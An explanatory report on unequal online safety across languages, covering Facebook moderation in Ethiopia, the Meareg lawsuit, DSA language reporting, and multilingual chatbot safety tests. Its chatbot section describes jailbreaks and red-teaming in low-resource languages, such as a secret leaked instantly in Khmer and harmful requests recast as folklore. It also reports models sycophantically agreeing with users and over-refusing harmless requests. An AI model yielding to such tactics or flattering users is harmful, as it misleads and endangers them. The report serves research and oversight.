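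The problem with dialects also affects people other than Palestinians. Between 2024 and 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, studied how platforms moderate Maghrebi (North African) Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. Its researchers surveyed users and interviewed moderators, among others. They found that companies treated Arabic as one language and gave Maghrebi posts to moderators from elsewhere in the Arab world. Kiswahili moderators likewise had to judge posts from countries whose slang and politics they did not know well. Tamil speakers described harmful posts that stayed up and political posts that disappeared. Many of them write Tamil in Latin letters, which confuses software trained on the Tamil script. The researchers found little sign of any moderation in Quechua.

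Interviews and surveys of this kind are better at finding how a system fails than how often it fails. But they reveal a weakness in the obvious remedy of making companies publish the number of moderators for each language. A platform could report hundreds of moderators for "Arabic" and have none who understands Algerian Arabic.

### Governments that ask for removals

Victims of hate speech called for more moderation in Ethiopia, but so did a government fighting a war. In February 2020 parliament passed a law against hate speech and disinformation that provides for prison sentences and under which platforms should take down such content within 24 hours of being notified. Human rights groups objected that its definitions were vague enough to cover ordinary criticism. An official who wants a journalist's report removed can call it disinformation, and a moderator with a day to decide will find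 it safest to take the report down.

The government was also not a neutral party on Facebook. In June 2021 the company removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the state's cyber-security agency. The agency's head later accused Facebook of deleting posts by patriotic Ethiopians and announced plans for a national rival. In November 2021 Facebook removed a post by the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, for inciting violence, after he called on citizens to take up arms and "bury" the Tigrayan forces.

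Language coverage gives a company some defence against this kind of pressure. In Myanmar, Facebook had relied on officials' translations of the posts they complained about, which made it hard to dispute their complaints. A company with its own Amharic and Tigrinya speakers can at least check whether a post contains what a ministry alleges. Those speakers also need some independence, because moderators who live in the country, or have family there, may be easier to intimidate than an English speaker in Dublin.

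### The case in Nairobi

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. On 3 November 2021, a group of men followed him home from work and shot him dead outside his house. In the preceding weeks, Facebook posts had shown his photograph, named his neighbourhood and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party whose forces were fighting the government. He did not use Facebook. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts repeatedly and that Facebook responded eight days after his father's death, more than three weeks after the family first alerted it. One of the posts was still up in December 2022, a few days before Abrham sued, according to Foxglove's *Death by design* (2022).

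Amnesty International examined the professor's killing in its October 2023 report on Meta and northern Ethiopia. It concluded that Meta had contributed to human rights abuses against Tigrayans through weak moderation and algorithms that spread hateful posts, and it called on the company to compensate the victims. Some commenters on the posts about the professor had complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. These comments are strong evidence of what the posts were for, but they do not prove that the killers had read the posts, which a court would have to decide. Amnesty is also not a detached observer, since it has formally joined the lawsuit and employs one of the people suing.

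That person is Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser whose reports on the war drew threats on Facebook and who now lives in Kenya. He and Abrham Meareg filed the case in Nairobi on 14 December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that defends the country's constitution. They want the court to order Facebook to stop promoting hatred and to demote incitement, as it did after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They also want an apology, a fund for victims of at least $1.6 billion, and enough moderators for the languages handled from Nairobi. According to Toussaint Nothias, an academic at New York University, they ask for moderators with the necessary "linguistic skills and socio-cultural understanding".

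Language is central to their complaint. They say Facebook moderated only three of Ethiopia's 85 languages, although the company named four in 2021. Meta would not tell Olson how many moderators worked at the Nairobi hub, which served a population of more than 500 million. But the hub did cover Amharic, and an organisation supporting the case told the court that moderators there had failed to remove the posts Abrham Meareg reported. The failure in his father's case therefore looks more like the result of a team that was too small, too slow or badly instructed than of missing language coverage.

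Meta asked the High Court to dismiss the case. It argued that it was an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events had happened in Ethiopia, and that its terms of service require disputes to be heard in California. Its contractor in Nairobi had stopped moderating in March 2023. In California the petitioners would probably have faced a defense under Section 230, the law that barred the Rohingya plaintiffs' claims, so the argument about location could decide the case.

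On 3 April 2025 Justice Mugambi rejected Meta's request. The ruling, published by Kenya Law as *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), held that decisions by moderators in Kenya could affect human rights beyond its borders, and that this was enough for the court to hear the claims. The judge also found that the claims raised questions of general public importance, including whether there was "intentional algorithmic bias" against some regions, and referred the case to the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges to hear it. The ruling did not decide those questions. Amnesty International reported that Meta immediately asked for permission to appeal.

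The petitioners' discrimination claim is the most interesting one for safety parity. They argue that Facebook treats users in some countries better than users in Africa, in breach of Article 27 of Kenya's constitution. As the court summarised it, the claim rests on race and on ethnic and social origin, but Article 27 also lists language among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, and it applies to private parties as well as the state. A judgment on that ground could come close to an outcome duty, because the court would have to compare the protection that different users received. It would also have to choose which groups to compare. Kenyans who post in English are African users too, and the advertisement test suggests that they were no better protected than those who post in Swahili.

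Free-expression advocates support the petitioners, which is some reassurance about censorship. One of them, Article 19, joined the case but warned the court that its answer would affect the speech of millions of people either way. An order to hire moderators who understand the languages they review would threaten speech less than an order to remove more posts. But the hub whose staffing the petitioners complained about has closed, so the judges would have to decide which languages and which workplace a hiring order covers.

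The High Court was due to hear Meta again on 12 November 2026, on its objections to new evidence the petitioners want to add. The trial had not begun almost four years after they filed the case. Gathimba writes that the truce in Tigray has meanwhile collapsed.

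## The Digital Services Act, 2022 to 2026: language coverage becomes something platforms must report

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large". These companies must translate their terms of use, consider language when they assess risks, and act on the risks they find. The platforms must also publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. The Act does not require these companies to protect speakers of those languages equally well.

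### What the Act asks for in each language

Article 14(6) comes closest to an outcome duty. It requires very large platforms and search engines to publish their terms and conditions in the official languages of every member state where they offer their services. It is easy to check whether a Latvian version exists, but the article guarantees only that document. Article 16 requires a way to report illegal content that is "easy to access and user-friendly", and does not mention language. A regulator could reasonably hold that an English form, like the one Facebook gave its users in Myanmar, fails that test for people who read only Latvian, but the company could plausibly dispute this.

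Article 34, which contains the phrase about "regional or linguistic aspects", requires companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. One of the listed risks is harm to the right to non-discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on language. If a platform removed 90% of violent threats in German but 40% in Slovak, it would have trouble leaving that gap out of an honest assessment, but Article 34 would not require it to close the gap.

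Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have identified. It lists eleven kinds of measure they may use, including better resources for moderation, and the Act's preamble mentions moderators' "local expertise". This is also a process duty, but the word "effective" strengthens it somewhat, because a measure that leaves Slovak speakers in as much danger as before is hard to defend as effective.

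Under Article 35, however, a company's duty depends on the level of risk, not on how well it protects other users. If threats in Slovak stay up long enough to endanger people, the company must act even if threats in German stay up just as long. Once it has reduced the danger from Slovak threats to a tolerable level, it may still protect German speakers better. Article 35 is therefore more like a loosely worded minimum standard than a rule requiring equal protection.

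How much the Act demands for a small language depends on what is proportionate. The preamble ties this partly to the company's economic capacity, so Meta and Google would struggle to argue that they cannot afford a few more moderators. They could still argue that a classifier for half a million Maltese speakers costs too much for the harm it would prevent, and the Act does not settle whether they would be right.

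Article 42(2) requires very large platforms to disclose, every six months, the people they assign to moderation for each applicable official language of the member states, along with those people's qualifications and linguistic expertise. They must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language for which they use it. A platform that truthfully reports having no Maltese-speaking moderators has complied with Article 42, although it may still fall short of Article 35.

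The Act's text requires these language figures only from platforms, not from search engines. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, a web page for the general public, suggests that search engines must also report on their moderators' linguistic expertise, but it carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as an interpretation of the law. The distinction between platforms and search engines also affects how much of this applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated under the Act in 2026.

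### How a platform must count its moderators

The Act did not specify how well a moderator has to know a language, and each company chose its own format for the first reports. The European Commission then set common templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which platforms had to use for the period from July 2025.

A moderator now counts towards a language if they understand it at level B2 or above, the fourth of six levels on the Common European Framework of Reference. Someone at B2 can read newspaper articles and follow most films in the standard dialect, but may well miss slang, a regional insult or a veiled threat, which moderators of Palestinian and Maghrebi Arabic got wrong. The threshold keeps companies from counting people who know a few phrases, but it is a low bar for judging hate speech.

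A moderator who knows German, French and English counts once in each of those rows and once in the total. The rows count people who can read each language, not the hours they spend moderating in it. A hypothetical company with 100 trilingual moderators could therefore report 100 speakers each of German, French and English, even if they spent nearly all their time on English posts.

If a platform has no staff for a language, it must enter a zero rather than leave the row blank. It must also explain how it counted its staff. These requirements are modest, but the zero stops a company from hiding a gap by omitting the language.

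Under the templates, platforms report three measures of their automated moderation in each language. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of removed posts that deserved removal, so low precision means over-blocking. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the system caught. Platforms leave a post out of the language figures if the offending part is only an image.

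### Moderators by language, 2023 to 2025

The first reports appeared in October and November 2023. X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294 moderators worldwide and counted them all as English speakers. It reported 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and 2 for Italian, which some 60 million people speak. *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, an analysis by DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found that X had listed Arabic and Hebrew but left out Greek and Swedish. Neither X nor LinkedIn had any staff for Danish, and TikTok had one or two people each for Maltese and Irish. LinkedIn covered eleven official EU languages, explaining that its website supported only twelve, and mistakenly omitted English from its list.

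X's next report showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% and no longer had any moderators for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian or Polish, according to Euronews (2024). It still had moderators for seven of the EU's 24 official languages. A company representative told Euronews that X had hired more people to deal with organised threats and that automated tools were more effective than human moderators.

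Other companies reported much broader coverage. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, compares Meta's, TikTok's and YouTube's reports for late 2024. The table gives the overview's figures for one large, one medium and one small language, along with the approximate number of people in the EU who speak each.

| Language | Speakers in the EU | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
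|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | about 90 million | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Polish | about 38 million | 112 | 146 | 230 |
| Estonian | about 1 million | 6 | 17 | 10 |

INACH concludes that moderation capacity is very limited for smaller languages. This is right in absolute numbers, but Estonian has more reviewers per speaker than German or Polish on Meta, TikTok and YouTube. For every million speakers, Meta has about six reviewers for Estonian, about five for German and about three for Polish. A rule requiring equal staffing per speaker would therefore do nothing for Estonians, and might even let the platforms cut their Estonian teams.

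These ratios don't show whether a team is large enough to keep someone on duty around the clock. Four full-time people, the number of Burmese speakers Facebook had in 2015, are too few. Meta's six Estonian reviewers can just about manage it, but its four Latvian reviewers can't, and its one Maltese reviewer is off duty for more than three quarters of the week. A small language therefore needs more moderators per speaker than a large one to get the same response to a threat posted on a Saturday night.

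The number of posts in a language is probably a better measure of how many moderators it needs than the number of speakers. The preprint *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderators with the volume of content in each language and found large disparities. The Media Leader reported that on X, Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts. Relative to volume, Spanish had 7% as many moderators as English, and Portuguese had 9%. YouTube, by contrast, gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators than English. So widely used languages can be neglected too, and the gap on X is at least partly the company's choice.

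### What the staff figures conceal

Comparisons with English need particular caution. Meta reported 212 English reviewers and YouTube 4,187. YouTube is unlikely to give English twenty times the attention that Meta does, so much of the difference probably comes from how each company counts. Meta also reported 3,110 reviewers for Spanish and 2,088 for Portuguese, more than for German and French together, because many of these people work on posts from Latin America. The Spanish figure is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers understand politics in Spain.

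A moderator counted as an English speaker may also handle posts in other languages, either by using machine translation or because the content can be judged without reading it. YouTube had 5,747 reviewers it classed as "Agnostic", more than it had for any language. They mostly judge content such as nudity, for which language does not matter, but they also receive some videos whose language YouTube cannot identify. The number of Maltese moderators therefore understates how well Maltese speakers are protected against some harms, such as pornography. It is a poor measure of their protection against others, such as threats, which a person or system can judge only if it can read Maltese.

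According to INACH, software alone made about 72% of Facebook's removals for hate speech and 89% of Instagram's. A platform with few Estonian moderators could therefore still protect Estonians well if its classifier worked well in Estonian. X defends its staff cuts with the same argument, so the accuracy figures matter more than the staff figures.

### Accuracy in the first harmonised reports

The first reports to use the new templates were due at the end of February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the common format would make platforms easier to compare, but it has hardly done so for language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that only four of the eight large platforms they examined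 had reported accuracy by language.

| Platform | Languages with their own figures | Overall accuracy | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| TikTok | none, reported by country | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Snapchat | none, reported by country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
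| YouTube (user content) | none, reported by country | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | none | 92% | 96% | 93% |

Trujillo and colleagues list 22 languages for LinkedIn but elsewhere say it reports by country, so that number is uncertain. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts, so it used countries instead. Countries are a poor substitute for languages because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, and one for Germany includes posts in Turkish and Arabic.

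A system with a reported accuracy of 100% can still miss nearly half of the posts it should catch. Suppose 50 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 26 of them plus one post that breaks no rule. It has made 25 mistakes in a million decisions, 24 of them missed posts, so its accuracy rounds to 100%. Its precision is 96%, because 26 of its 27 removals were right, and its recall is 52%, because it caught 26 of the 50 posts that broke the rules. These are the figures Facebook reported. Harmful posts are rare, so nearly any system that leaves most posts alone will score well on accuracy. Recall is more useful to a user worried about threats, and precision is more useful to one worried about censorship.

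Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure, because somebody has to find the harmful posts that the software missed. In the imaginary case above, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain an average of 0.5 harmful posts. A platform with six Estonian reviewers is unlikely to have them read hundreds of thousands of posts to estimate recall. It may sample more selectively, for instance by taking more posts that the software rated as suspicious, but then the result depends heavily on the method. The template has no column for sample size or margin of error, so an Estonian recall figure based on a dozen posts would look as reliable as a German one based on thousands.

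The platforms calculate these figures themselves, and they evidently do not all measure the same thing. YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% for user content would mean that its software misses nearly every harmful video, yet it reported almost 100% for advertisements. The European Commission may have contributed to the confusion. It tells platforms to report recall "for automatically removed content", but recall depends on the harmful content that nobody removed. X's 99% and Facebook's 52% are not good evidence that X is better at finding harm. Facebook may simply have looked harder for content it had missed, and a rule that punished low recall would give it a reason to look less hard.

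A comparison between two languages on the same platform is more useful, because the company has presumably used the same method for both. If Facebook's recall were 60% in German and 30% in Estonian, the gap would be worth investigating even if both figures were somewhat wrong. Only Facebook and Instagram have published figures that allow this comparison for every official language. X published accuracy figures for seven languages, so at least ten of the 17 languages for which it had no moderators in 2024 also had no published accuracy figure in late 2025. For those languages, outsiders cannot check X's claim that automated tools do the job better.

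X's own records also seem inconsistent with that claim. Platforms must send the Commission's public database a notice explaining each moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X reported making nearly all its decisions there without automation, although it made practically all of them on the day the content was posted. They consider this implausible. X's transparency report was much better than its database entries, and they suspect that separate teams produced the two.

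Even the staff figures contained odd mistakes. TikTok used country codes instead of language codes for seven languages, and X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. X's discrepancy may come from the rules, which count total moderators in full-time equivalents but speakers of each language as individuals. Most platforms published a second round of harmonised reports in August 2026.

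### Languages that nobody has to count

The templates cover the 24 official languages of the EU. Catalan is not one of them, although about nine million people speak it, more than speak Danish. Platforms therefore don't have to report how many Catalan-speaking moderators they employ or how accurate their software is in Catalan. In its first report, Google put staff who had moderated Catalan, Basque, Breton, Occitan or Corsican into a single category called "Unknown", according to DFRLab. The templates also leave out Turkish, which is an official language of Cyprus but not of the EU, so they are arguably narrower than the Act, which refers to the official languages "of the Member States".

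The required reports also leave out languages that immigrants and other minorities speak. Roughly a third of people in Latvia speak Russian at home. Meta must report how many reviewers it has for Latvian (four), but not how many read Russian, which may matter as much for safety there. In 2023, TikTok and Facebook voluntarily disclosed that some of their EU moderators worked in languages they didn't have to report, and TikTok gave Turkish and Arabic as examples. Such disclosures help, but a company can stop making them when they become embarrassing.

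The duty to assess risks covers more languages than the duty to report. Article 34 concerns risks in the EU and does not limit "linguistic aspects" to official languages. A platform whose Tigrinya-speaking users in Sweden face threats over the war in Tigray should therefore consider those threats in its assessment, even though Article 42 does not require it to count its Tigrinya-speaking moderators. The same threats against people in Ethiopia fall outside Article 34 unless they also create a risk in the EU.

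People outside the EU may still benefit indirectly. If Meta improved its Tigrinya classifier for users in Stockholm, it could also use it in Tigray at little extra cost. The Act does not require Meta to do so, or to publish how the classifier performs there. The reports can also give a misleading impression of worldwide coverage, because Spanish, Portuguese, French and English are official EU languages that are widely spoken elsewhere. Burmese, Amharic and Oromo are not official EU languages, so the reports contain the least information about the countries where weak moderation has done the most damage.

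### Enforcement and the published risk assessments

The Commission came closest to enforcing language coverage in May 2024, after X dropped its Polish and other moderators. It asked X for internal documents on the cuts and pointed to the fall in coverage from eleven languages to seven (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*). The request was part of an investigation into X opened in December 2023, not a finding that X had broken the law. The disclosure duty worked roughly as intended, since the Commission learned of the cuts from X's own report.

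*Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, in the European law journal eucrim, reports that the Commission fined X in December 2025 over deceptive design, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, and that other parts of the investigation were continuing. As of February 2026, no decision under the Act had been based on language coverage. One likely reason is that the other grounds are easier to prove. An official can establish that an archive of advertisements lacks required information by looking at it. To show that X's Polish coverage was inadequate, the Commission would have to identify a systemic risk, such as incitement in Polish, and then argue that X's software did not address it effectively.

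The published risk assessments should supply some of that evidence. When the first ones appeared in late 2024, civil society groups complained that they focused on what users post, neglected risks from platform design, and gave little data on whether the companies' measures worked. According to eucrim, the board of national regulators that advises the Commission has also stressed that systemic risks come from a platform's design and large-scale effects, not from individual posts. For language, the lack of data is the more serious weakness. A company can write that it takes linguistic differences into account without stating how long a threat in Slovak stays up compared with one in German. INACH found the same gap in the transparency reports, none of which broke down hate speech enforcement by country.

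The public also sees less than the regulators do. Companies have up to three months after receiving the independent audit of their compliance to publish an assessment, and they can remove passages that are confidential or that might expose a weakness to attackers. There is a fair case for the second exception, because a published list of languages in which a filter fails would help people evade it. But Slovak speakers would need the same list to show that they are poorly protected. The Commission receives the full version, so it could make the comparison itself.

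The regulators' board must also publish its own yearly report on systemic risks, broken down by member state. The Act does not require a breakdown by language, so a Russian-language incitement campaign that reached people across the Baltic states would be reported, if at all, as three separate national problems.

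## Chatbots, 2023 to 2026: what tests show about safeguards in different languages

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading model, refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. Another early study in the review found that chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages, even when users had no bad intentions.

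Researchers have since tested many more models and languages. They have usually found weaker protection outside English, but the gap varies widely, and for some models protection is weakest in English. Some of the published percentages are also less reliable than they look.

### The joint test by AI safety institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with government bodies from seven other countries and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes gave the same prompts to two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime,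 intellectual property violations, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. People fluent in each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning that they were relevant and did not help with the harm.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The rate was slightly lower in most languages than in English, and in every language it was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language.

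Differences between languages were larger within individual categories than in the overall averages. French and English were about 1% apart overall, but both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on one set of questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points lower in French on resisting jailbreaks. A company that published only the overall score could have claimed that its model was equally safe in French and English. Jailbreak resistance was generally the weakest category. By the Japanese institute's count, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. On privacy, however, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14 points lower.

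The institutes finished testing around February 2025, so these results are for models that are now old. They also ran most prompts only once and had few graders per language. Vij and colleagues treat the scores as indicative and put more weight on what they learned about testing methods.

### Tests by people who speak the languages

Singapore has also organised red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, held the first in late 2024 and describes it in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in four models, and more than 300 other people took part online. IMDA told participants to write as ordinary users would, and they still collected 1,335 successful prompts. A single message was enough in 86.1% of these. Flattering questions, such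 as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked well.

Prompts in regional languages made up 69.4% of the successes and English prompts 30.6%. This suggests weaker safeguards outside English, but these shares also depend on how many prompts participants wrote in each language. If two thirds of all prompts were in regional languages, the safeguards may have been about equally weak in English and the regional languages. IMDA notes that the participants' command of each language also influenced the result.

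The 2026 exercise involved 14 countries and tested whether simulated apps could keep information secret. In the most striking example in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get a secret out of an app in English, but got it immediately in Khmer with a simple question. The organisers observed that apps tended to leak information faster in languages their developers had not tuned them for. The Khmer example is only one person's experience with one app, and practice may have helped if that person tried English first.

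Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. The test documented harmful answers in all four West African languages, so the failures are real, but its design makes the size of the gap doubtful. It used only 14 requests per language, so one answer moved the score by seven points. The English requests were blunt, while many of the others presented the same aim as folklore, history or fiction, so the framing differed as well as the language. The software also recognised refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could count a valid refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

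### When English is the weakest language

Zhang and colleagues' study of 61 model configurations is the strongest evidence that safeguards do not always work best in English. They gave each configuration 315 requests from a published set of harmful prompts, in English and in nine translations, and ran each version ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

A failure rate doesn't show why a model fails. A model might answer a dangerous question in Swahili because its safeguards are weak in every language, because most models fail on that question, because models handle Swahili badly, or because something about that question makes it harder to refuse in Swahili. To separate these explanations, the researchers applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They used it to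 estimate four main quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model robustness | How reliably a model gives safe answers in general |
| Prompt difficulty | How hard a request is to handle safely in English |
| Language difficulty | How much harder requests in a language are on average than in English |
| Prompt-specific gap | How much harder one request is in one language than the other quantities predict |

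In simplified form, the method subtracts the three kinds of difficulty from the model's robustness and converts the result into the probability of a safe answer. A result of zero means a 50% chance, and a higher result means a higher chance. Suppose a model has a robustness of 2 and a request has a difficulty of 1. In English the result is 1, or a 73% chance of a safe answer. If Swahili adds a language difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to 62%. If this request also has a prompt-specific gap of 1 in Swahili, it falls to 38%. The language difficulty affects every request in Swahili, so the developer probably needs more safety training in that language. The prompt-specific gap affects only this request and may have a much narrower cause, such as a bad translation.

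The full equation also gives more weight to requests that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and allows for a model being more or less robust in a particular language than it is in general. The second adjustment is needed because the differences between languages varied so much from company to company. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. All 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations failed most in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time overall, so its higher failure rate in English has little practical importance.

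The 22 configurations probably come from only six or seven models, because the researchers ran each model at up to four settings that control how varied its answers are. With a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but this group included eight GPT configurations that were not in the first group, and eight fewer Grok configurations. Whether a model looks weakest in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

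Nobody has explained the reversal. The main set of prompts was written in English, so its requests might work best in that language. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the second set was built differently, but that only partly settles the concern because both sets relied on translation. They also read 300 pairs of answers and confirmed the pattern of a detailed harmful answer in English and a short refusal in the other language.

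These results point to a problem with using English as the benchmark for parity. Grok gave an unsafe answer to about one request in eight in Bengali, yet it would have met a rule that only required other languages to be as safe as English.

Low-resource languages still had particular problems. In Javanese, 44% of the requests the researchers compared were harder to handle safely than in English, even after allowing for the general difficulty of the language. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Gaps tended to be larger for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more when the researchers repeated the same request, so testing each request only once is less reliable in those languages.

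### Failing to recognise harm, or failing to refuse

When a chatbot answers a dangerous request in Burmese that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but failed to refuse. The answer can look the same in both cases, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internal workings of three small open models to tell the two apart.

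In tests across 23 languages, the models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. In the low-resource languages, Google's Gemma 2 refused 70.3% of harmful requests, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 refused 28.8%.

A language model represents a request as a long list of numbers while processing it. The researchers averaged these numbers for harmful requests in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages to give any new request a harmfulness score. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The numbers therefore distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, often even in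 languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model normally refuses.

When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models refused many more of these requests, though they still answered some. The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language to adjust the threshold. Before this correction, the models refused harmful requests in these languages about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and the correction raised that difference to 54.5 points.

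If this holds for larger models, it weakens the argument that small languages are too expensive to protect, because 64 examples cost very little. However, the three models are small and fairly old, and the correction needs access to a model's internal workings, which developers have but outside testers of a commercial chatbot usually don't. The correction also left a large gap, so it could supplement safety training in Amharic or Burmese but not replace it.

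Developers' choices also affect sycophancy, a failure in which a model agrees with whatever the user believes. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six small open models in 38 languages. They gave each model an opinion and two prepared replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing, and measured which reply the model assigned a higher probability. This avoids having to grade garbled text, because the model doesn't write anything.

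All six models agreed more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points and was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones. Sarvam-M, which its developer built for Indian languages, did no worse in low-resource languages such as Hindi and Tamil than in high-resource ones, but it had the largest increase in the languages almost absent from its training. Its developer's work evidently protected only the languages it covered.

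### Less protection and less useful answers

Safety training can make a model less useful, for example when it refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found that models often lose more usefulness in languages where their safeguards are weaker.

Researchers compared each of four open models with an altered version that no longer had the model's normal tendency to refuse. A model that writes poor Thai will give worse answers in Thai with or without safety training, so this comparison let the researchers isolate what the safety training had changed.

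The researchers asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An AI judge chose the more helpful reply to each question. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of questions for which the judge preferred the altered version. If that share were 60% in Korean and 50% in English, the safety cost would be 10 percentage points higher in Korean. The researchers measured the benefit separately, as the reduction in unsafe answers to harmful requests.

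Across the four models, most non-English results showed a smaller benefit and a higher cost than English, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. Chinese often had nearly the same benefit as English but still a higher cost. Qwen3 had a low cost in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there. Thai on Meta's Llama 3.3 was an exception, where both the benefit and the cost were slightly higher than in English. Thai was the only one of the five languages that Meta officially supports for that model.

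Refusals explained only part of the loss of usefulness. On two of the three sets of questions, the models refused hardly more often than their altered versions, yet their answers were less useful, mainly because they gave fewer practical steps and covered less. A test that only counts refusals would miss this. The results depend on an automated judge and on questions translated by GPT-4o, and the altered models only approximate models that never had safety training.

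Filters can also fail the same people in two ways, by missing harmful text and by blocking harmless text. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a simple word list to two current multilingual AI filters. The test cases used similar words in harmful and harmless ways, such as a slur used as an insult or reclaimed by the group it targets. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful uses from harmless ones.

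More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the technology improved. One system flagged the most harmless content in the same language in which it missed the most harm. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety technology, so they have some interest in showing that existing filters are poor. But their results also show why reporting only over-blocking can mislead, because a filter that doesn't work in a language may flag nothing and so appear to treat its speakers very fairly.

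### What automated judges miss

Most of these studies used automated judges because grading thousands of answers by hand is slow and people who can do it in Telugu or Yoruba are hard to hire. In the joint institute test, the automated judge and human graders disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and no more than 5% in English.

The kind of disagreement matters more than the amount. For Japanese, the institutes published a breakdown of 400 answers from each model to one of the three sets of prompts.

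| Japanese answers | Unacceptable to human graders | Also unacceptable to the judge | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (400 answers) | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Model 2 (400 answers) | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers and never rejected one that the human graders had accepted. It found about half as many unacceptable Japanese answers from Model 1 as the human graders did, and just over a third as many from Model 2.

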